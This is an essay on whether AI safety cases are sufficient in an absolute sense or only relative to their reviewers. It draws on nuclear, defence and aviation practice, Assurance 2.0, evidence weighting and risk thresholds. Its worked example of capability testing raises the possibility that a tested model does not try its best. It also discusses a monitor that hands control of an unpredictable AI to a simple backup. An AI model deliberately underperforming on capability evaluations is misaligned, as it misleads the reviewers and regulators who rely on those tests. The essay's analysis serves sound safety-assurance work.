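# Whether an AI safety case can be judged sufficient absolutely or only relative to its reviewers

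## What a safety case is and what "sufficient" can mean

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, as do makers of military aircraft and, in the last few years, developers of large AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the three usual steps. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then someone with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether the system may go ahead.

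The reviewer has to judge whether the case is sufficient. Sufficiency might depend only on the argument, which either supports its conclusion or doesn't, whoever reads it. Or it might depend on the reader, since an engineer who helped build the system can fill in missing steps that a stranger can't. The most familiar definition of a safety case includes both ideas.

### Origins

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Until then, companies had mostly shown that their plants were safe by following specific design rules. Critics came to think that such rules gave companies no reason to look at the safety of the whole system. Regulators began to set goals and left companies to argue that they had met them. Railways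 followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The offshore regulations date from November 1992, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator. Defence and aviation also adopted the method. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out an argument as a diagram of linked claims.

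The change from rules to goals created the problem of sufficiency. An inspector now has to judge an argument rather than check, for example, whether a pipe has the thickness a rule requires. Buhl and colleagues list this as a drawback of safety cases, because review is subjective and a bad case will sometimes pass. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, therefore writes guidance to help its inspectors exercise "regulatory judgement". Results can't settle the matter either. Practitioners mostly believe that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on face validity.

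Safety cases for AI are recent. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) classified the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. By 2026, developers were producing arguments of this kind, including Anthropic's risk reports, and OpenAI had guidelines for safety cases.

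Some specialists from the older field doubt that AI developers have adopted much more of the safety case than its name. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an established safety case covers a system from its design until it is scrapped, while AI developers mostly make their case at the end of development, from tests that found nothing bad. Engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of that argument.

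### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components.

- The **objective** fixes what "safe enough" means. Their example treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million per year, or more, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The **scope** is the set of conditions under which the case holds: which model, with what safeguards, open to whom, for how long, and after what changes the developer must write a new case.
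- The **evidence** consists of observable facts, such as test results or a report from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave.
- The **argument** breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence supports those claims.

A safety case's argument distinguishes it from a folder of test results or a list of good practices. The argument also has to meet the burden of proof, because the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

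A claim is a statement presented as true in a safety case, and the top-level claim is the one the whole case has to establish. Each claim needs a warrant, which is the reason the evidence or lower-level claim beneath it supports it. Suppose a model fails a test on writing malicious software, and the developer concludes that the model cannot help with cyberattacks. The warrant would be that any model able to help with cyberattacks would have passed the test. Developers can easily leave out the warrant. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

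A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. For example, the script that scored the malware test might have been broken and marked correct answers as wrong. Claims in a safety case are almost never certain, so a defeater could in principle arise against any of them. British defence contracts use a similar concept, "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a specific safety claim, and they require contractors to run engineering processes that can detect it. But a reviewer can raise a defeater without any evidence and then ask the developer to rule it out.

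A gap, by contrast, is a premise, warrant or piece of evidence that the argument needs but the written case does not contain. The missing piece may well be true, and a reviewer who knows it is true can supply it. The completion of the case is what reviewers add in this way, from their own knowledge or from further inquiry.

Every real safety case has gaps, some of them deliberate. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen saw safety cases growing bureaucratic and did not want them to include the detail of every risk assessment. He thought it enough for a safety case to indicate the methods and where to find the rest. But Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, worry that safety arguments often leave out important considerations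 and that the people who evaluate them may not notice.

### "Compelling, comprehensible and valid"

The best-known definition of a safety case comes from *DEF STAN 00-056 Part 01*, a UK Ministry of Defence standard for defence contractors. It defines a safety case as an argument that, together with its evidence, makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and environment. The Ministry's list of definitions doesn't include these three adjectives, which are not all of the same kind.

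Buhl and colleagues call an argument valid if the subclaims imply that the developer has met the objective. Validity is therefore a property of the argument and doesn't depend on who reads it. If two reviewers disagree about whether the implication holds, at least one of them is mistaken.

A safety case is "comprehensible" only relative to a reader. A case that a reactor physicist follows easily may be opaque to the minister who has to sign it. The UK Ministry of Defence allows for this by asking contractors for a different document for each audience: a safety case report for the people accountable for buying the equipment, a safety summary for those who integrate and operate it, and a command summary for those accountable for it in service.

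"Compelling" is the least clear of these terms. It ordinarily describes an argument's effect on people, and a weak argument can have that effect too. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose list of traps Haddon-Cave passes on, warns that coloured, hyperlinked argument diagrams make readers overconfident, although nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes in it. Defining a compelling case as one that *ought* to convince a rational reader helps somewhat, but the verdict still depends on the reader, because two rational readers may properly reach different verdicts on the same text if only one of them knows how the tests went.

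The rest of the UK Ministry of Defence's material also mixes standards that depend on people's judgment with standards that don't. Contractors must show that their arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". In logic, a sound argument is a valid one with true premises, so soundness depends only on the argument and the world, whereas trust requires someone who trusts. The Ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for its project teams, states that one purpose of the evidence and arguments is to let people reach agreement on whether the claim of tolerable safety is valid, though the claim's validity doesn't depend on their agreement.

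Habli and colleagues quote a looser version of the definition, in which the argument is only "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe. This version is more practical because it allows a safety case to fail. If a safety case had to be compelling and valid by definition, a bad argument would not count as a safety case, and every safety case would automatically be sufficient.

### Four questions about one case

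Someone who asks whether a safety case is good enough may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Is the system safe?
2. Does the written case support the claim that the system is safe?
3. Is this reviewer justified in accepting the claim?
4. Does this reviewer accept it?

These questions are easy to confuse because when all goes well the answer to each is yes. The answers differed for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft had a safety case, which the original manufacturers had taken four years to write at a cost of several hundred thousand pounds. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session. Yet 40% of the risks in it, including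 the fatal one, were still open or lacked proper mitigation, and it did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel was close to intense heat.

The aircraft was unsafe, the written case did not support the claim that it was safe, and the people who signed the case were not justified in accepting it, because four in ten risks were unresolved. Those risks count against the case, and they were there before XV230 took off. The crash alone would not prove the case inadequate, because a case can properly support the claim that a disaster is very unlikely and the disaster can still happen.

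The question of justification also depends on whose justification is meant. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew most about how the aircraft behaved in service, so they were the people most likely to see what was missing from its safety case. None of them helped write it, and very few knew it existed.

### A small example

A much simpler case has the same structure. A developer wants to deploy a model, M2, in a setting D, and claims that M2 cannot cause a certain harm H there. For example, H might be serious help with a biological weapon, and D a public chat service. The only fact in the written case is that the model the developer tested, M, failed all 20 tasks in a test suite. M2 is not quite the same as M, since the developer may have trained M further after the tests or connected it to new tools.

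The fact about M does not yet bear on the claim about M2. To connect them the argument needs three premises, and the developer has written down none of them:

1. Any model that is able to cause H in D, and that tries its best, passes at least one of the tasks.
2. M tried its best.
3. If M2 can cause H in D, so can M.

Suppose that M2 could cause H in D. Then by premise (3), M could too. By premise (1), a model that had this ability and tried its best would have passed at least one task, and by premise (2), M did try its best. But M failed all 20 tasks, so M2 cannot cause H in D.

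The conclusion does not follow without all three premises. Without (1), the tasks might test the wrong skills or be harder than causing the harm. Without (2), M might have failed the 20 tasks only because the testers prompted it badly or because it did not use its full ability. Without (3), M2 might have gained the dangerous ability after the tests ended. Running more tests does not fix this, because a suite of 200 tasks would make premise (1) easier to believe but would not support premise (3).

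Arguments of this type, which hold that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to do the damage, are called inability arguments. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rely on them. Clymer and colleagues set out their standard form, which includes equivalents of all three premises. It requires that a model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the dangerous strategies, that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, and that the model stays incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. They add that the testers must be about as good at thinking up dangerous strategies as the users and AI systems will be, but admit that this could be hard to justify because no team is likely to think of everything. In the small example, this problem falls under premise (1).

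Even if M2 is harmless, the written case still does not support the claim. An engineer who ran the tests, knows how hard the team worked to draw out M's abilities, and has checked every change between M and M2 may well be justified in accepting the claim, but a regulator who has only the sentence about 20 failed tasks is not. Either might accept or refuse it for other reasons, such as a deadline or a general distrust of the company.

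People who disagree about sufficiency can agree on all of these answers. Their dispute is over which of them the word "sufficient" should follow.

On the absolute view, a safety case is sufficient when its written argument and evidence support the top-level claim without the reviewer having to add anything (stand-alone sufficiency). The case for M2 is then insufficient for both the engineer and the regulator until the developer writes down the three premises and gives good grounds for each.

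On the relative view, a safety case is sufficient for a given reviewer if they can correctly complete it with the knowledge, access and time they actually have (reviewer-relative sufficiency). The single sentence about M may then be sufficient for the engineer but not for the regulator.

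## The absolute view: a case is sufficient when it is sound and no credible doubt remains

The strongest form of the absolute view comes from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer at City St George's, University of London. Their method, Assurance 2.0, grew out of work on aircraft and nuclear reactors, where testing alone cannot establish safety. An airliner should suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that a test to show this would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore have to understand why the system is safe, and the safety case has to explain it.

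Under Assurance 2.0 a case passes if it meets four conditions:

- Every step of reasoning is deductive, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are.
- The evidence is strong enough for a reviewer to accept the claims that rest on it.
- The developer has answered every defeater that anyone has found, or has accepted it as a residual doubt.
- The residual doubts are few and small, and the developer has assessed the risk from them.

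Bloomfield and Rushby call the result indefeasible justification.

### Deductive steps

Most safety arguments don't start out deductive. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) borrows an example from the safety researcher Michael Holloway. A teenager wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and the teenager's father asks for a safety case. Tim has met all the legal requirements, has never had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These facts are reassuring, but they don't prove that Tim will drive safely, because they could all be true of a boy who got his licence last month and has never driven in the rain.

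In Assurance 2.0, the writer must add a side-claim stating whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. If an argument shows that the design deals with each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete and that the team has considered the hazards in combination as well as singly. The side-claim needs its own support, such as evidence that the team diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis. In the case for M2, the premise that M could cause H if M2 can would be a side-claim.

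Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives two reasons for being this strict. If the premises of a step only suggest its conclusion, either the step is missing a premise or it is fallacious. A writer who knows the missing premise should add it, and one who doesn't has no idea how much doubt it represents.

Rushby's other reason is that real safety cases are too large for anyone to hold in their head, so reviewers have to check them piece by piece. This works for deductive steps, because each conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, but not for a step with an admitted gap, because reviewers have to trust that some other part of the case takes care of it.

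The software that Bloomfield, Rushby and their partners built for Assurance 2.0 can check that all the claims in an argument connect to a single top-level claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. But it doesn't interpret the claims, so people have to decide whether each step is deductive and whether the premises are true. Even a formal proof that a program meets its specification counts only as one more piece of evidence in the case.

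### How to weigh evidence

Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about what somebody measured from a claim about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where its planes needed more armour. Those that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need it most. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count left out the planes that hadn't returned, many of which had probably been hit in the engine. The measurement was accurate, but the useful claim people drew from it was wrong.

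In the M2 example, the measured claim, E, is that M failed all 20 tasks, and the useful claim, C, is that M cannot cause H. The posterior probability P(C given E), which is how likely C is once the reviewer has seen the evidence, is an obvious but flawed measure of how much E supports C. Someone who was nearly sure of C before the tests will be nearly sure afterwards even if the tests were worthless.

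Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also ask how well the evidence separates C from its opposite. One of their measures comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

The top of the fraction is the chance that a model unable to cause H would fail every task, and the bottom is the same chance for a model able to cause H. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the reviewer has learned nothing about C. A positive logarithm means the evidence supports C, and a negative one means it counts against C.

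In a hypothetical example, developer A was already 98% sure that its model was harmless, and it set tasks so hard that even a dangerous model would fail all of them nine times in ten. Developer B had no opinion beforehand and set tasks that a dangerous model would fail only one time in fifty.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in C before the tests | 98% | 50% |
| P(E given C) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
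| P(E given not C) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in C after the tests | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.04 | 1.69 |

Both developers end up about 98% sure. Developer A's tests raised its confidence by only a fifth of a percentage point, and it had the rest of that confidence before testing. Developer A may well be right about its model, but its evidence doesn't justify the claim. Developer B's tests multiplied the odds in favour of C by almost 50.

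Good's measure doesn't depend on the prior probability of C, so reviewers who disagree about that prior can agree on how strongly the tests support C. They still have to agree on P(E given not C), the probability that a dangerous model would fail the tests, which is hard to estimate for AI models. It depends on whether the tasks fit the harm and whether the model tried its best. The case for M2 assumes both, which sets the probability to zero.

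The two ways of measuring can give very different results. Rushby describes a model of software that has passed both its tests and a formal verification. The tests are only as good as the rule that decides whether the software has passed, so he adds an expert's opinion that the specification is clear enough to test against. This barely changes the posterior probability, but it raises a measure related to Good's, which runs from -1 to 1, from 0.49 to 0.76.

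Few reviewers will have precise probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby let them use a scale from "certain" to "very surprised", or make the comparison informally. Once the evidence for a claim passes some threshold, the claim counts as settled in the rest of the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby show from the probability formulas that new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but unsurprising if C is also true. A model that has failed 20 tasks will probably fail the next 20 of the same kind whether or not it is dangerous, so the extra failures add little. A developer would do better to run a different kind of test, such as training M on the harmful task to see whether the ability appears.

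Weighing evidence can also mislead. The claim "M cannot cause H, and later training left M2 no more capable than M" becomes more probable when M fails the tests, even though the tests have no bearing on its second half. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is that each part of a joint claim needs its own support.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

Anyone reviewing an Assurance 2.0 case can attach a doubt to any part of it, and the case then no longer counts as sound. The developer must turn the doubt into a specific defeater and investigate it. If the defeater is true, the developer changes the argument or the system. If it is false, the developer records why in the case for later reviewers with the same doubt. A true defeater usually makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false. For example, if the script that scored M's tests was broken, it doesn't follow that M is dangerous.

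Other methods are more lenient. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scheme called Baconian probability, which counts the defeaters that the developer has resolved. A case with nine resolved out of ten scores 9|10. The scheme doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the unresolved one might lead to deaths. Under Assurance 2.0, the same case fails until the developer refutes the tenth defeater or shows that it poses too small a risk to matter.

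Some defeaters will always fall into this last group. Engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good evidence that two is enough for any mission they expect. A third fault could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby let the developer keep such a doubt in the case, marked as residual, after estimating how likely it is that they have misjudged it and how bad the consequences could be. They sort these doubts into four levels:

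- **Significant:** one such doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself. It can't stay as a residual doubt, and the developer has to remove it or reduce the risk.
- **Minor:** one is tolerable, but many together might not be. When people review warnings that an automatic code checker couldn't settle, ten such judgments might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- **Manageable:** the developer has shown that a group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total.
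- **Negligible:** the doubts are trivial however often they occur, like a code checker's complaints about style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain when the case is finished.

### Where indefeasibility comes from

The idea of indefeasible justification comes from an old problem about knowledge. Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief, and philosophers broadly accepted this until the twentieth century. Bertrand Russell described someone, whom Rushby calls Alice, who looks at a clock that reads two and concludes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Alice has a reason for her true belief, but she is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier published further examples in 1963, and philosophers have been trying to repair the definition ever since.

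One repair is to require that the justification be indefeasible, meaning that no further truth would overturn it. Rushby, paraphrasing the philosopher John Barker, says that if your belief is justified in this way, what you don't know can't hurt you. Alice fails this test, because she would lose her reason for thinking it was two o'clock if she learned that the clock had stopped. A developer whose broken scoring script marked every answer wrong would also fail, even if M happened to be harmless. Rushby says that in a safety case Alice would be at fault for not considering the hazard of a faulty clock.

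Rushby softens the idea when he applies it to engineering. He says that ideally there is no new evidence that would change our minds but, "more realistically", we cannot imagine any. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. The philosophers' condition depends on all the facts, including undiscovered ones, while the engineers' condition depends on what competent people can think of after a serious search.

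Even the softer version requires much more than a persuasive argument. For Rushby, an objection that still stands defeats a safety case, however much evidence supports the case, unless the developer has shown that the objection is too small to matter. The Ministry of Defence's word "compelling" doesn't include this rule. Civil courts don't apply it either, since one side can win on the balance of the evidence while the other still has a good point that nobody has answered.

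### The argument and its premises

The argument for the absolute view has four premises:

1. If a step in a safety argument is not deductive, then either the argument has a gap or the step is a mistake.
2. A gap or a mistake can hide a flaw in the system, and nobody can judge the size of a gap without knowing what belongs in it.
3. A case that meets all four conditions of Assurance 2.0 has no gap or mistake that would change the decision.
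4. Whether a case meets the conditions doesn't depend on who reads it.

If all of these premises are true, a case is sufficient exactly when it meets all the conditions, whoever reviews it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for the first three premises. Premise (4) is stronger than their method needs, but the absolute view requires it.

A natural objection to premise (1) is that deductive steps only move the uncertainty elsewhere. If nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete, adding the premise "this list is complete" makes nobody safer. Rushby accepts that every safety case is, strictly speaking, uncertain, because nobody is omniscient. But he denies that the extra premise is a trick, because it gives reviewers a definite claim to doubt. They can ask how the team looked for hazards and how well that method has worked before. All the uncertainty is then in the evidence, where people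 have tools for weighing it.

This is a good reply, but it also shows that the deductive requirement achieves little by itself. Anyone can make a bad argument deductive by adding the premise "if the model failed the tests, it is safe". The case then depends on whether the evidence for that premise meets the threshold. Still, the requirement would have exposed the missing warrant that Feakins and colleagues found in an AI safety case template. The complaint is correct, but it doesn't undermine the absolute view.

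A related problem is that a sound argument needs true premises, while engineers reason from simplified models that are not strictly true. *Understanding* (2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, uses her term "felicitous falsehoods" for such simplifications and suggests that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly. The obvious fix is to have the premise state that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. That premise can be true, but someone has to decide how accurate the model needs to be.

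Premise (2) is too strong, and Rushby's own paper contains the counterexample. The guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Committees chose them, and Rushby admits that nobody has a good account of why they work. Yet as of 2017 investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in how developers wrote software under the guidelines. A long record like this limits how dangerous the gaps can be, even though nobody knows how to fill them. A defender of Assurance 2.0 could make the record a premise, but would then need evidence that future aircraft and methods will resemble past ones. Rushby doubts that they will, since both are changing. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so premise (2) holds well enough there.

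The usual objection to premise (3) is that nobody can list every defeater, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim otherwise. They write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that "indefeasible assurance does not amount to certainty". They want a search thorough enough for people to reasonably believe it has found every important defeater. Developers should try to break their own arguments, and then several reviewers with different points of view should try too.

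How far such a search can be trusted depends on the system. Rushby says that near-complete insight is credible only where engineers can predict both the system and the world around it. Aircraft meet this condition partly because regulators require it. A plane may carry as many as 30 separately certified control laws for different flying conditions, because a single adaptive one would be too hard to predict. AI models are far less predictable. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why an AI system is safe, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply the reasons. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It assumes that developers will have blind spots and recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find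 flaws.

Rushby proposes basing the safety case for a system with an unpredictable component on simpler parts. A monitor watches the unpredictable component and hands control to a crude but well-understood backup when that component approaches danger. The argument then has to cover only the monitor and the backup. For a public chat service, the backup can simply be a refusal to answer. But the monitor would have to recognise serious help with a biological weapon in any wording, and a monitor able to do that might be nearly as hard to understand as the model.

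So the objection remains a practical problem for AI. Developers of frontier models can rarely be confident that they have found all the defeaters that matter, and an honest reviewer applying Assurance 2.0 today would probably have to fail most of their cases. This doesn't refute the absolute view, because a case can meet or miss a standard even if nobody can tell which.

The most serious objection is to premise (4). The definition of indefeasibility mentions "credible" doubts, and somebody has to judge which doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby's tools leave people to judge soundness, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that human judgment is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. They answer that the method gives reviewers narrow technical questions, such as whether these premises imply that conclusion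 or whether this evidence supports that claim, so reviewers don't have to form an overall impression of a few hundred pages.

That helps reviewers agree, and a standard isn't relative just because someone has to judge whether it is met. A doctor has to judge whether a bone is broken, but whether it is broken doesn't depend on the doctor. The credibility of a doubt, however, does depend on the information it is judged against. Suppose the developer gave M2 a new search tool after the tests, and only one engineer knows. The possibility that M2 can do more than M is an urgent doubt to her, but it may look far-fetched to a regulator who has read that M2 is "M with minor fixes".

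If "credible" means credible in light of all the facts, then premise (4) is true, and the search tool makes the case for M2 defeasible, whoever reads it. But no reviewer has all the facts, so none could apply this standard directly. If "credible" means credible given what the reviewers know, they can apply the standard, but premise (4) is false and the verdict may change with the reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether "we are confident", which fits this second reading better.

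A defender of the absolute view could take a middle position and define a credible doubt as one that a competent reviewer with full access to the system and plenty of time would take seriously. The verdict would then be the same for everyone, and real reviewers could come close to applying this standard. This seems the best version of the view. But it defines sufficiency by reference to an imagined reviewer, and a case could pass while leaving out things that such a reviewer would know or find out, so it is weaker than stand-alone sufficiency, under which the reviewer adds nothing.

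Assurance 2.0 already relies on readers in this way to some extent. To keep arguments short, Bloomfield and Rushby move technical material into separate documents called theories, such as an explanation of why a certain kind of test shows that a program contains no unintended functions. These documents are part of the wider safety case, so the written case is complete, but a reviewer who can't follow a theory can't tell whether the developer has applied it properly. *Understanding* lists ways of demonstrating "grasp" among the things Assurance 2.0 still needs to develop.

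The definition of indefeasibility also refers to a decision, since a doubt counts only if it could change that decision. A doubt that would stop the release of a model with dangerous biological knowledge might not stop the release of a spam filter. Bloomfield and Rushby say the threshold has to balance confidence against cost. Two regulators who read the same case and agree about every fact in it could choose different balances.

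## Whether a numerical risk threshold makes sufficiency absolute

A law could stop two regulators from choosing different balances by setting the same risk threshold for both. For example, it could allow the release of a model only if the safety case shows less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a figure Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration. Judging a case would then seem to require only calculating the risk and comparing it with the threshold, which should give the same result whoever does it.

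### The aviation standard

Civil aviation has long used a numerical risk threshold. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the working life of all the aircraft of one type. The limit is one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance.

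The number of failure conditions is an assumption. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the overall risk the target allows.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also relies on more than a numerical threshold. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes its methods as a supplement to engineering judgment. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability rule, because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probabilities. It asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

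Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, explains how an argument can support a claim that would take far too long to test, using a formula from the researchers Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. It starts from the fact that software can fail only if it contains a fault:

P(no failure in n flights) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − q)^n

Here q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. For the whole life of an aircraft type, Rushby takes n to be between 100 million and a billion.

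Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the software has no fault, and thinks that faulty software would fail once in a million flights.

| Flights (n) | Contribution if there is no fault | Contribution if there is a fault | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 9.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 million | 90% | 3.7% | 93.7% |
| 100 million | 90% | almost 0 | 90.0% |

The chance of no failure stays at or above 90% no matter how many flights there are, so a fairly ordinary level of confidence in the software supports a claim about a very large number of flights.

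A 10% chance of a fault may still seem too high, and Rushby points out that if regulators approved ten aircraft types on this basis, they should expect one to have faulty software. But if the software has already flown many times without failing, any fault it has probably causes failures only rarely. Strigini and Povyakalo calculated the worst case for values of P(no fault) above 90%, and found that the chance of survival stays well above this floor as long as the software has already completed more than a tenth of the n flights without failure. Manufacturers build up these flights gradually, first in testing and then in regular service.

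Rushby knows of no other credible scientific account of how certification works in practice. But P(no fault) is a subjective probability, so a reviewer who put it at 50% would get a floor of 50% for the same software. Rushby concedes that such numbers rest on "very subjective grounds" and that the final decision to accept a case is a human judgment.

The formula would also be harder to apply to a public chat service. It treats flights as independent trials, but people who want help with a weapon can keep rewording a request and tell each other what works. A million harmless conversations are therefore weak evidence about the next attempt by someone determined. Dangerous answers are also harder to detect than airliner crashes, and a developer may never learn that its model gave one.

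### The risk from a flawed argument

A risk threshold applies to the system, but reviewers also have to decide how far to trust the argument that the system meets it. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny and whose forecasts of sun have come true 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate measures the forecaster's reliability. A developer can trade the level of risk it claims against confidence in that claim. A claim that its model poses no cyber risk at all is hard to believe, but a claim that the chance of losses above some amount is at most a few percent is easier to support.

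Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how the two combine. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. The actual risk also includes what happens if it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the developer of M2 argues that the risk of harm H is one in a million. Two reviewers check the calculation and find nothing wrong. They also agree that if the argument has a flaw they missed, the risk is 1%. They disagree only about how likely such a flaw is.

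| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1% | 10% |
| Risk from the case where it is sound | 0.99 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| Risk from the case where it is flawed | 100 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Total risk | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With a legal limit of 0.1%, the first reviewer passes the case and the second narrowly fails it, though both have read the same document. The developer can't settle the disagreement by arguing that the risk is lower, because changing the one in a million to one in a billion would barely affect either reviewer's total.

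The developer can only partly account for the chance of a flaw in the safety case itself. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for mistakes in its own steps, for instance by supporting the same point in two ways. But no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument, which might be flawed too. The reviewer therefore always has to make some allowance for flaws that the written case can't supply, which counts against the view that a threshold makes sufficiency absolute.

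When a developer claims a risk below one in a million, doubt about the argument can raise the estimate far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. For moderate risks, doubt works in both directions, since the true risk could also be lower than the developer claims.

There is also no standard figure for how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions in medical journals. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but the rate estimated with a statistical model was between 0.1% and 1%, assuming every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even this range is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, since many flaws are never noticed.

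Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

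The safety argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. But if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to observe that, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the gap was harmless, but no one could have known that beforehand.

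The risk given a flawed argument is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues think few people would claim to have much idea of it. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the question mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk. A number that small is of little use to a reviewer, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is so much larger.

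### Adding up confidence

Reviewers might hope to calculate the chance that an argument is sound from their confidence in its parts. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true, and a reviewer is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

The claims in a safety case are rarely independent. The same team may have run all the tests, so one bad habit could make several claims wrong. A reviewer might be 99% sure of each of 20 claims. If the claims are all true or all false together, the reviewer can be 99% sure of the whole set. If at most one of them can be false, the figure is 80%, the lowest possible. With 100 claims, the range is from 0 to 99%. To narrow the range, the reviewer has to judge how the claims are related.

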